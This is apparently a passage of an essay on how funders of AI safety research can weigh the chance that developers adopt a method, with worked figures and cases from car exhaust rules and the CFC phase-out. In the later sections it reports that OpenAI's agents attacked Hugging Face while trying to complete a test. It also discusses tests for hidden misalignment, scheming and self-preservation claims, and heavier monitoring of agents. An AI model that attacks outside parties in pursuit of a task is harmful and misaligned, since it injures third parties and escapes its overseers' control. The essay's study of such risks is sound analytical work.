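Researchers use RE-AIM widely, but rarely early enough to change what they fund. D'Lima, Soukup and Hull (2022), in *Evaluating the Application of the RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, reviewed 157 articles from 2011 to 2017 and found that eight used it for planning and the other 149 used it only to evaluate a programme. Among articles that named the dimensions they used, 90% covered adoption, up from 75% in an earlier review, and 77% covered maintenance. Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019), in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*,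 note that researchers also confuse adoption by settings with participation by individuals. An AI researcher could make the same mistake by counting the engineers who have downloaded a tool instead of the companies that use it on models they release.

### Paying for research or for adoption

A low adoption-adjusted value may mean that a funder should spend the next dollar on adoption, not that it should drop the agenda. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2005), in *The value of implementation and the value of information*, compare these options for medical treatments by imagining four states of the world, which combine current or perfect information about a treatment with current or perfect use of it. The differences between the states show the most that a health service could gain from further research or from better uptake. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation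 considerations*, a review of such methods, found 16 studies that used this approach, more than used any other.

The same comparison works for the two invented agendas if we replace perfect information about whether a treatment is worth using with certainty that the research will work.

| | Agenda A (misalignment test) | Agenda B (training data) |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimates | 0.012 | 0.042 |
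| Research certain to work | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Adoption certain | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Both certain | 0.400 | 0.100 |

For the misalignment test, certain adoption would add nearly four times as much value as certain success in the research. For the training data, certain success in the research would add more. Funders can't guarantee either, so the cost of smaller improvements matters too. Raising the test's chance of adoption from 10% to 20% would double its value, while raising its chance of working from 30% to 40% would increase it by a third.

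Work on adoption may be useful even if this particular test fails. An outside evaluator with the power to delay a release could use someone else's test, so setting up that evaluator has benefits beyond Agenda A.

### Choosing a base rate

Estimates like the 10% and 70% in the example can start from past adoption rates in software security, medicine and AI. These rates range from 7% for signed internet domains to 95% for compulsory two-step login on GitHub, so the choice of comparison matters more than any later adjustment. The best comparison is a case in which companies had to do roughly what the agenda requires, under similar pressure. Alston and colleagues likewise prefer adoption surveys for particular technologies to statistics for a whole sector, and they use the surveys only as a benchmark.

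For Agenda A, the funder needs to estimate separately how likely developers are to run the test and how likely they are to act on a bad result, because the evidence for the two is very different.

To estimate the chance that a developer runs the test, the funder could start from the 26% of diabetes drug trials whose sponsors posted results when American law didn't require it. The comparison is weak because posting a result isn't the same as carrying out a check, so the funder has to adjust the figure. Adjusting the odds is easier than adjusting the percentage, because repeated adjustments can't push the chance above 100%. A chance of 26% is odds of about one to three. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and similar sponsors, and a leading AI developer is a large company with compliance staff, so the funder might triple the odds to one to one,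 or 50%. A three-week test costs much more than posting results, which might halve the odds. Some developers already run alignment audits and could add another fairly easily, which might double the odds. The final estimate is 50%, with a reasonable range of perhaps 30% to 70%.

Only the 26% and the threefold difference come from data, and the threefold difference comes from trials that the law did cover. Writing down each adjustment is still better than giving only the final 50%, because a reader who thinks the cost should reduce the odds by more can change that one figure.

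Developers have a much shorter record of acting on bad results. In 2026 they delayed or paused work for weeks or a few months, mostly over problems they knew how to fix. Anthropic had by then dropped its commitment to a pause that might have lasted years. A funder might estimate a 20% chance, with a range of 5% to 40%, that developers would act on signs of hidden misalignment with no known remedy. For a fault that engineers can repair in a month, 60% might be more reasonable.

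Multiplying the central figures gives the 10% for Agenda A. The extremes give a range from 1.5% (0.3 × 0.05) to 28% (0.7 × 0.4). A wide range is appropriate because a company unwilling to run a test probably wouldn't act on the result either. If the two estimates were unrelated, this range would be too wide, since both would be unlikely to be at their lowest together.

The closest comparisons for Agenda B are methods such as training on human feedback, which developers quickly adopted because it improved their products. Published examples leave out most methods that companies tried and abandoned, so the funder might estimate a 70% chance of adoption, with a range of 40% to 90%.

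Even at 28%, Agenda A's chance of adoption is below the 35% it needs to overtake B. But if B's chance is only 40%, A needs only 20%. B is therefore the better choice on the central estimates, but the ranking could reverse. It would be worth spending some money to learn more about adoption before committing a large budget to either agenda, for instance by asking developers' staff what they would do with a failed test. These figures also describe developers as they are now, and there are serious objections to marking an agenda down because developers would refuse its results today.

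### Questions for a funder

Most of the inputs depend on facts that a research proposal can supply. A funder could ask the applicants:

- Who would have to do something differently, and what would it cost them in money, time and lost capability?
- What must a developer do after a bad result, who would make that decision, and how long might it take?
- What happens if the model keeps failing?
- Which developers could use the method, and how much of the risk comes from the others?
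- Would the method still be usable at a company where ten people wanted it and had 1% of the computing power?
- What would developers probably do if nobody funded this work?
- If the method turned out to be faulty, how would anyone notice, and which other precautions might developers have dropped by then?
- By what date does the method have to be in use, and what could make it stop working?

Bowman's plan for repeated audits, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, is one of the few proposals that address the question about repeated failure. Under the plan, if a model keeps failing in the same ways, staff would change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem feasible. The plan doesn't specify what the company would then do with the model, which is what the funder most needs to know.

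Applicants want the money, so their answers will tend to be optimistic. Alston and colleagues suggest three remedies for the same problem in agriculture: comparing forecasts with past results, having other experts review the forecasts, and later checking what each programme achieved against what its scientists predicted.

Estimating the chance of adoption requires forecasts that somebody can check. If an agenda aims to produce a test for models, for example, the funder could forecast a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, at least three of five named developers will have reported running the test on a model before releasing it. "Developers will find this useful" is too vague to check. The funder should make the forecast conditional on the research working, or a failed experiment will look like a refusal to adopt.

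The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if developers adopt the test and 0.09 if they don't. Suppose a funder gives ten agendas a 30% chance each and developers adopt three of them. The funder's average score is 0.21. Assuming that developers would adopt all ten, which is the effect of leaving adoption out of a proposal, would score 0.70, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.25.

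Ten agendas are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one, and adoption may take years. Funders could learn faster by pooling their results and by also forecasting early steps toward adoption, such as whether a developer will try the method on one of its own models within a year.

The funder should forecast separately whether a developer will act on a bad result. It can score this forecast only if a model fails and outsiders learn of the failure. If no developer has reported a failure by the deadline, the funder should leave the forecast unscored. Counting it as a success would reward the funder for trusting a developer that had never faced the decision, or had faced it without reporting the failure.

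## Is it a mistake to discount research that developers would refuse today?

The funder in the previous example ranked a test for hidden misalignment below better training data, largely because developers had only a 10% chance of using the test. There are five main arguments that this is a mistake. Some are against using adoption estimates at all, while others are only against basing them on developers' present attitudes.

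### Leaving persuasion to others

Technical researchers can say that persuading developers is somebody else's job, which is consistent with Christiano's distinction between reducing the alignment tax and getting it paid. Other people sometimes succeed at political persuasion. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups together helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

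Some people go further and think developers would be easy to persuade. One participant in an online discussion guessed that leaders of AI companies have enough private doubts to adopt an effective alignment method if offered one, and that a 60% chance of adoption would be easy to achieve. That may be right, but a funder who believes it should still include adoption in the formula, at 60%.

The division of labour also works only if somebody does the advocacy. *An Activist View of AI Governance* argues that policy ideas have almost no chance without dedicated advocates, and estimates that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate. The series it introduces is partly a fundraiser for the author's organisation, so the estimate may be biased. But it leaves out technical researchers, and including them would raise the ratio of researchers to advocates.

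A funder who relies on persuasion also has to count its cost. Suppose the misalignment test costs $1 million to develop and, with a 10% chance of adoption, would remove an expected 1.2% of the total risk. A $9 million campaign would raise that chance to 40% and the expected reduction to 4.8%. Counting the full 4.8% but only the $1 million development cost makes the test look ten times as cost-effective as it is. With both costs included, the test removes about 0.5% of the total risk per $1 million, less than half of the 1.2% per $1 million it would remove without the campaign.

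If the same campaign won adoption for ten such tests, each covering a different risk, each test's share of the cost would be $900,000, and each would remove about 2.5% of the risk it covers per $1 million. So the argument is good when one campaign can win adoption for many methods, such as a campaign for an outside evaluator who can delay releases, but much weaker when every method needs its own campaign.

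### Work that is ready when an accident happens

Developers may become much more willing to adopt safety research after an accident, but they could then use only work that was already finished. American drug law changed in this way after the Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters. OpenAI began monitoring its models much more heavily after its agents attacked Hugging Face, without a new law requiring it. A proposal for that much monitoring would probably have been rejected a month earlier.

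A funder can include this in the estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious accident that leaves developers time to respond, and that it would raise the chance of their adopting the misalignment test from 10% to 60%. The overall chance of adoption is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%, or 25%. That is two and a half times the original figure, but still below the 35% the test needs to overtake the training data. The chance of adoption would exceed 35% only if the accident were more likely than not.

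The accident also has to involve the risk that the research addresses. An attack by escaped agents gives a company a reason to watch its agents, but much less reason to abandon a model that might have hidden aims. The first clear sign of hidden misalignment could be the catastrophe it causes. Earlier signs may be easy to dispute, and Redwood Research expects the evidence from real events to be confusing enough for developers to partly discredit it.

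### Methods that make a rule possible

Legislators are reluctant to require something that nobody knows how to do, so a working method may lead to regulation even if every developer refuses it at first. A rule would also bind careless developers, which removes the disadvantage that voluntary safety work can create for careful ones. Car exhaust regulation is a good test of this argument because regulators first waited for a method and then set limits without one.

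In the 1950s, a Los Angeles County official wanted to require exhaust controls on cars sold there. The county's lawyers ruled this out until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

California later turned this principle into a formal policy, which Miller and Solomon (2009) describe in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*. The state would require controls once its regulators had certified two devices that worked at a reasonable cost, with two needed so that the first inventor wouldn't have a monopoly. In March 1964 the big carmakers said they couldn't meet the state's standard until 1967. Three months later, regulators certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, which made the standard compulsory for 1966. In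 August the carmakers announced that they could meet it in time by modifying their engines.

The carmakers never used any of the four devices, so a forecast of zero adoption would have been right. Yet the devices caused the requirement to take effect a year before the carmakers had said they could meet it. Valuing research by whether companies use it would miss this effect.

The California case also shows why somebody else may need to pay for such research. Many of the independent inventors left the field, complaining that the state's process was too unreliable to justify their investment. The policy also gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress, since a second certified device would trigger the requirement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of colluding for years to suppress competition in pollution controls, and they settled that October. An AI law that required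 only methods already shown to work might similarly discourage developers from showing that new methods work.

In 1970, Congress demanded 90% cuts in three pollutants from new cars by 1975, before anyone knew how to achieve them. No new American cars had catalytic converters in 1974, but about 81% of those sold in the 1975 model year had the first type of converter, according to the National Research Council's figures. The full cuts came after the law's deadline.

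A rule can come before the method for meeting it, but a method still helped to enforce this one. The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for a year if carmakers couldn't meet them, and the agency held hearings to decide whether to do so, as Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*. American carmakers said that meeting the standards was impossible. But according to *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation* (Tao, Garnsey and colleagues, 2009), the British company Johnson Matthey had already shown the EPA a platinum catalyst that met the 1975 standard. The EPA denied the carmakers' request for a suspension and told them to evaluate the catalyst.

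That account relies heavily on interviews with the scientist who led Johnson Matthey's work, so it may give the company too much credit. But the company had been studying catalysts since the early 1960s, mainly to clean up factory fumes. It could respond quickly to the law because it had started this research long before carmakers wanted its help.

The rule also led to research. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, examined patents and found that carmakers and their suppliers developed better controls under the standards that followed.

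### The substitutes that companies stopped looking for

Chemical companies once discounted their own research because nobody was likely to want the results. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Some producers began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. A funder at the time would have put the chance of adoption close to zero. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFCs by 1998, and they soon strengthened this to a complete ban.

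In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) estimated the Montreal Protocol's effect on research by comparing patents that mention 14 likely substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals with patents that mention industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Her main estimate is that the treaty increased patents on the substitutes by about 400%. A second method gave an increase of 135%. Patenting rose gradually instead of jumping in 1987, when the treaty was signed, which suggests that companies hadn't been hiding finished inventions until they needed them.

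By March 1988, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported phasing them out completely, when alternatives for the most important uses were still at least five years away (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). It introduced its first refrigerants of a new type in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994 (ACHR News, *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*). The Montreal Protocol has since ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

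This is evidence against the claim that regulation has to wait for finished research. But by the time of the negotiations, chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades. They still had to be checked for safety, made cheaply and fitted to existing uses by adapting equipment. Regulation came much earlier where a cheap alternative already existed. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978, when companies could switch to pumps, but industry blocked a 1980 proposal to freeze other uses.

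DuPont also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered the company a better market for new chemicals. An AI developer that was ahead on some safety method might likewise favour a law requiring it.

In both cases, regulators could measure compliance by testing a car's exhaust or counting tonnes of CFCs, even when nobody knew how to meet the target. Nobody can yet measure hidden misalignment reliably, so a legal limit on it would be unenforceable. This is a good reason to be lenient with research on tests that developers would refuse today. Once a trustworthy test existed, a law could set a standard and leave developers to work out how to meet it, much as Congress did with cars.

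A demanding target can fail even with a clear metric. In 1990 California required zero-emission vehicles to make up a growing share of car sales, eventually 10%, but it later changed the rule several times and scaled it back. Miller and Solomon credit the rule with speeding the arrival of electric and hybrid cars, but a safety measure that arrives years late may be no use for AI. A funder should count regulation as a possible route to adoption but allow for the chance that it fails.

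### Research that changes developers' minds

Research can make developers more willing to adopt a method by cutting its cost, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifiers. A funder can allow for this by forecasting whether developers would adopt the finished method, rather than today's version.

Research can also show that a danger is real, which is harder to score because developers don't adopt demonstrations. Suppose an experiment convinces developers that hidden misalignment is a serious problem, and this raises the chance that they adopt a test for it from 10% to 20%. The experiment then adds as much expected value as the test had before, although its own adoption rate is zero. To score such work, a funder has to count its effect on other agendas.

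Evidence can also help a developer that is already willing. Redwood Research points out that a hurried but reasonable company could accept more delay where scheming seemed likely and less where it didn't. A careless company may be harder to persuade. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* warned that such a company might stop its employees from publishing evidence of danger, or from looking for any. The commenter thought the company might also distrust outside research, and wasn't sure how to reconcile the two concerns.

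Some demonstrations deserve distrust. An opinion essay on the "projection problem" criticises researchers who look for their fears about superintelligent AI in current language models. A model given conflicting objectives will choose one and act on it. Researchers may report this as deception or self-preservation when it shows only that the model can reason through a scenario and that its training is fragile. By the same logic, the essay argues, a model that writes about universal oneness would show that future AI will be spiritual. Poor evidence of this kind makes the better arguments easier to dismiss.

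The author also thought current models were too inconsistent for long-term deception, a view that has not held up well. The Hugging Face attack happened to a real company, not in a researcher's fictional scenario. But OpenAI's agents were trying to complete a test, so the essay's distinction between a system with its own aims and one whose training failed may still apply. That distinction affects what a developer should do next, which is a reason for researchers to claim no more than their experiments show.

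### Cheap work that companies want anyway

Ranking research by how readily developers would use it could fill a funder's list with product improvements. The projection problem essay describes how researchers drift toward such work through steps that each seem reasonable. They start from the risk that advanced AI poses to humanity, conclude that alignment is the most important work, and try to align current models because those are the ones available. They end up doing the evaluations, attacks and monitoring that a company's own safety team would do. This work is useful, but companies have commercial reasons to pay for it.

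Research that makes current AI systems safer could speed up the development that worries these researchers. The essay compares them to philanthropists who fear self-driving cars but pay to make current ones safer, which would lead people to adopt the cars sooner. This is a version of the familiar problem of companies using safety gains to develop faster, except that here the speedup comes from higher sales.

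A commenter in another online discussion compared two projects. A developer is 90% likely to use the first, but it has almost no chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe. The second would reduce the risk, but the developer is only 30% likely to use it, and only if the researcher works hard to persuade the developer. The commenter concluded that the first project isn't obviously better. The example supports the stronger conclusion that the second is better, because the first has an expected benefit close to zero. If the second would remove 10% of the risk where developers used it, it would reduce the risk by 3% in expectation.

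This comparison is an objection to ranking research by adoption alone, but not to multiplying adoption by the share of risk removed. Subtracting the use that would have happened anyway further reduces the credit given to product safety.

Discounting for adoption can mislead funders because they can probably estimate adoption much better than the share of risk removed. Suppose a funder can't tell how much risk either project would remove and assigns 5% to both. The first project then scores 4.5% and the second 1.5%, so the useless project scores three times as high. Leaving adoption out would at least have produced a tie. A partial solution is to compare adoption only among agendas that address the same risk to a similar degree, and to decide separately how much to spend on each risk.

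Shlegeris, who has spent years on safety measures that a reluctant company might accept, admits to a related worry in the Redwood Research essay. Taking the company's point of view made the proposals more practical, but it may also have led Shlegeris to think too much about what people can do with limited influence and too little about how to change companies' behaviour substantially. Shlegeris has since become more interested in pushing companies towards larger sacrifices, but still thinks that measures requiring only small sacrifices are reasonably likely to prevent a good deal of harm.

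Some cheap or profitable work addresses grave risks. Anthropic's weapons classifiers let it sell a stronger model and also make it harder for a customer to build a biological weapon. A funder may have little reason to pay for the classifiers, since Anthropic already does, but that doesn't mean they are unimportant.

### How much time is left

Only the arguments about the division of labour and the bias towards easily adopted work challenge the practice of estimating adoption. If the first is right, researchers don't need to make an estimate, but funders still do. The second is about a practical risk that a careful funder can reduce. The arguments about accidents, regulation and changing developers' minds all assume that adoption matters. They imply that a funder should forecast how willing developers will be to use a method when it is ready.

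If timelines are short, a forecast of what developers will adopt moves closer to their present attitudes, because there is less time for a warning accident or a new law to change them. *Ten people on the inside* similarly assumes that if powerful AI comes soon, some competitive companies will probably have very little will to reduce the risk. Catalytic converters took about five years to reach most new cars after the 1970 law, and DuPont's new refrigerants arrived four years after the Montreal Protocol. Both would have been too late if the danger had been three years away. Developers can change software faster than carmakers can change factories, but they would still have to invent the safety method.

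Short timelines also make finished work more valuable if an accident happens. The chemical companies could restart their research after the treaty and still succeed, but AI developers might have only months to do theirs.

One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* argued that a technique matters only if developers deploy it in time. Another replied that plans differ so much in usefulness that the best one may work in only a minority of possible futures. In a further comment, someone complained that people had neglected the near future because it was hard to plan for.

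Suppose an expensive method takes four years to develop and removes 40% of the risk where developers use it, while a cheap one is ready now and removes 10%. Both are certain to work. If dangerous models arrive in three years, the expensive method is too late. If they arrive in ten, it has a 50% chance of adoption and removes 20% of the risk on average. The cheap method has a 40% chance of adoption in either case, so it removes 4% on average. The expensive method is the better choice unless the chance of dangerous models arriving in three years is above 80%. If the risk is twice as high in the three-year case, that threshold falls to 67%.

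### What would count against each side

It would count against funders who go by developers' present attitudes if several developers ignored a method for years, then adopted it within months of an accident. OpenAI's extra monitoring is only a partial example, because its own agents had caused the accident. The evidence would be stronger if competitors that had no part in the accident had added the same monitoring in response. A law that followed from a method no developer had used, as California's requirement followed from the four exhaust devices, would also count against those funders.

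Funders who ignore adoption should worry about methods that work and cost little but stay unused. OpenAI's unreleased text watermark is close to an example, but the company feared losing customers, so releasing it might have reduced revenue. A method that customers never notice would be a better test. If developers didn't use it either, even after an accident it could have prevented, the case for waiting until they become willing would look much weaker.

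Funders could list unused methods now, with the cost of each and a forecast of whether developers will adopt it, and check the list a year after the next serious accident. Without such a list, people will tend to remember only the methods that developers adopted.
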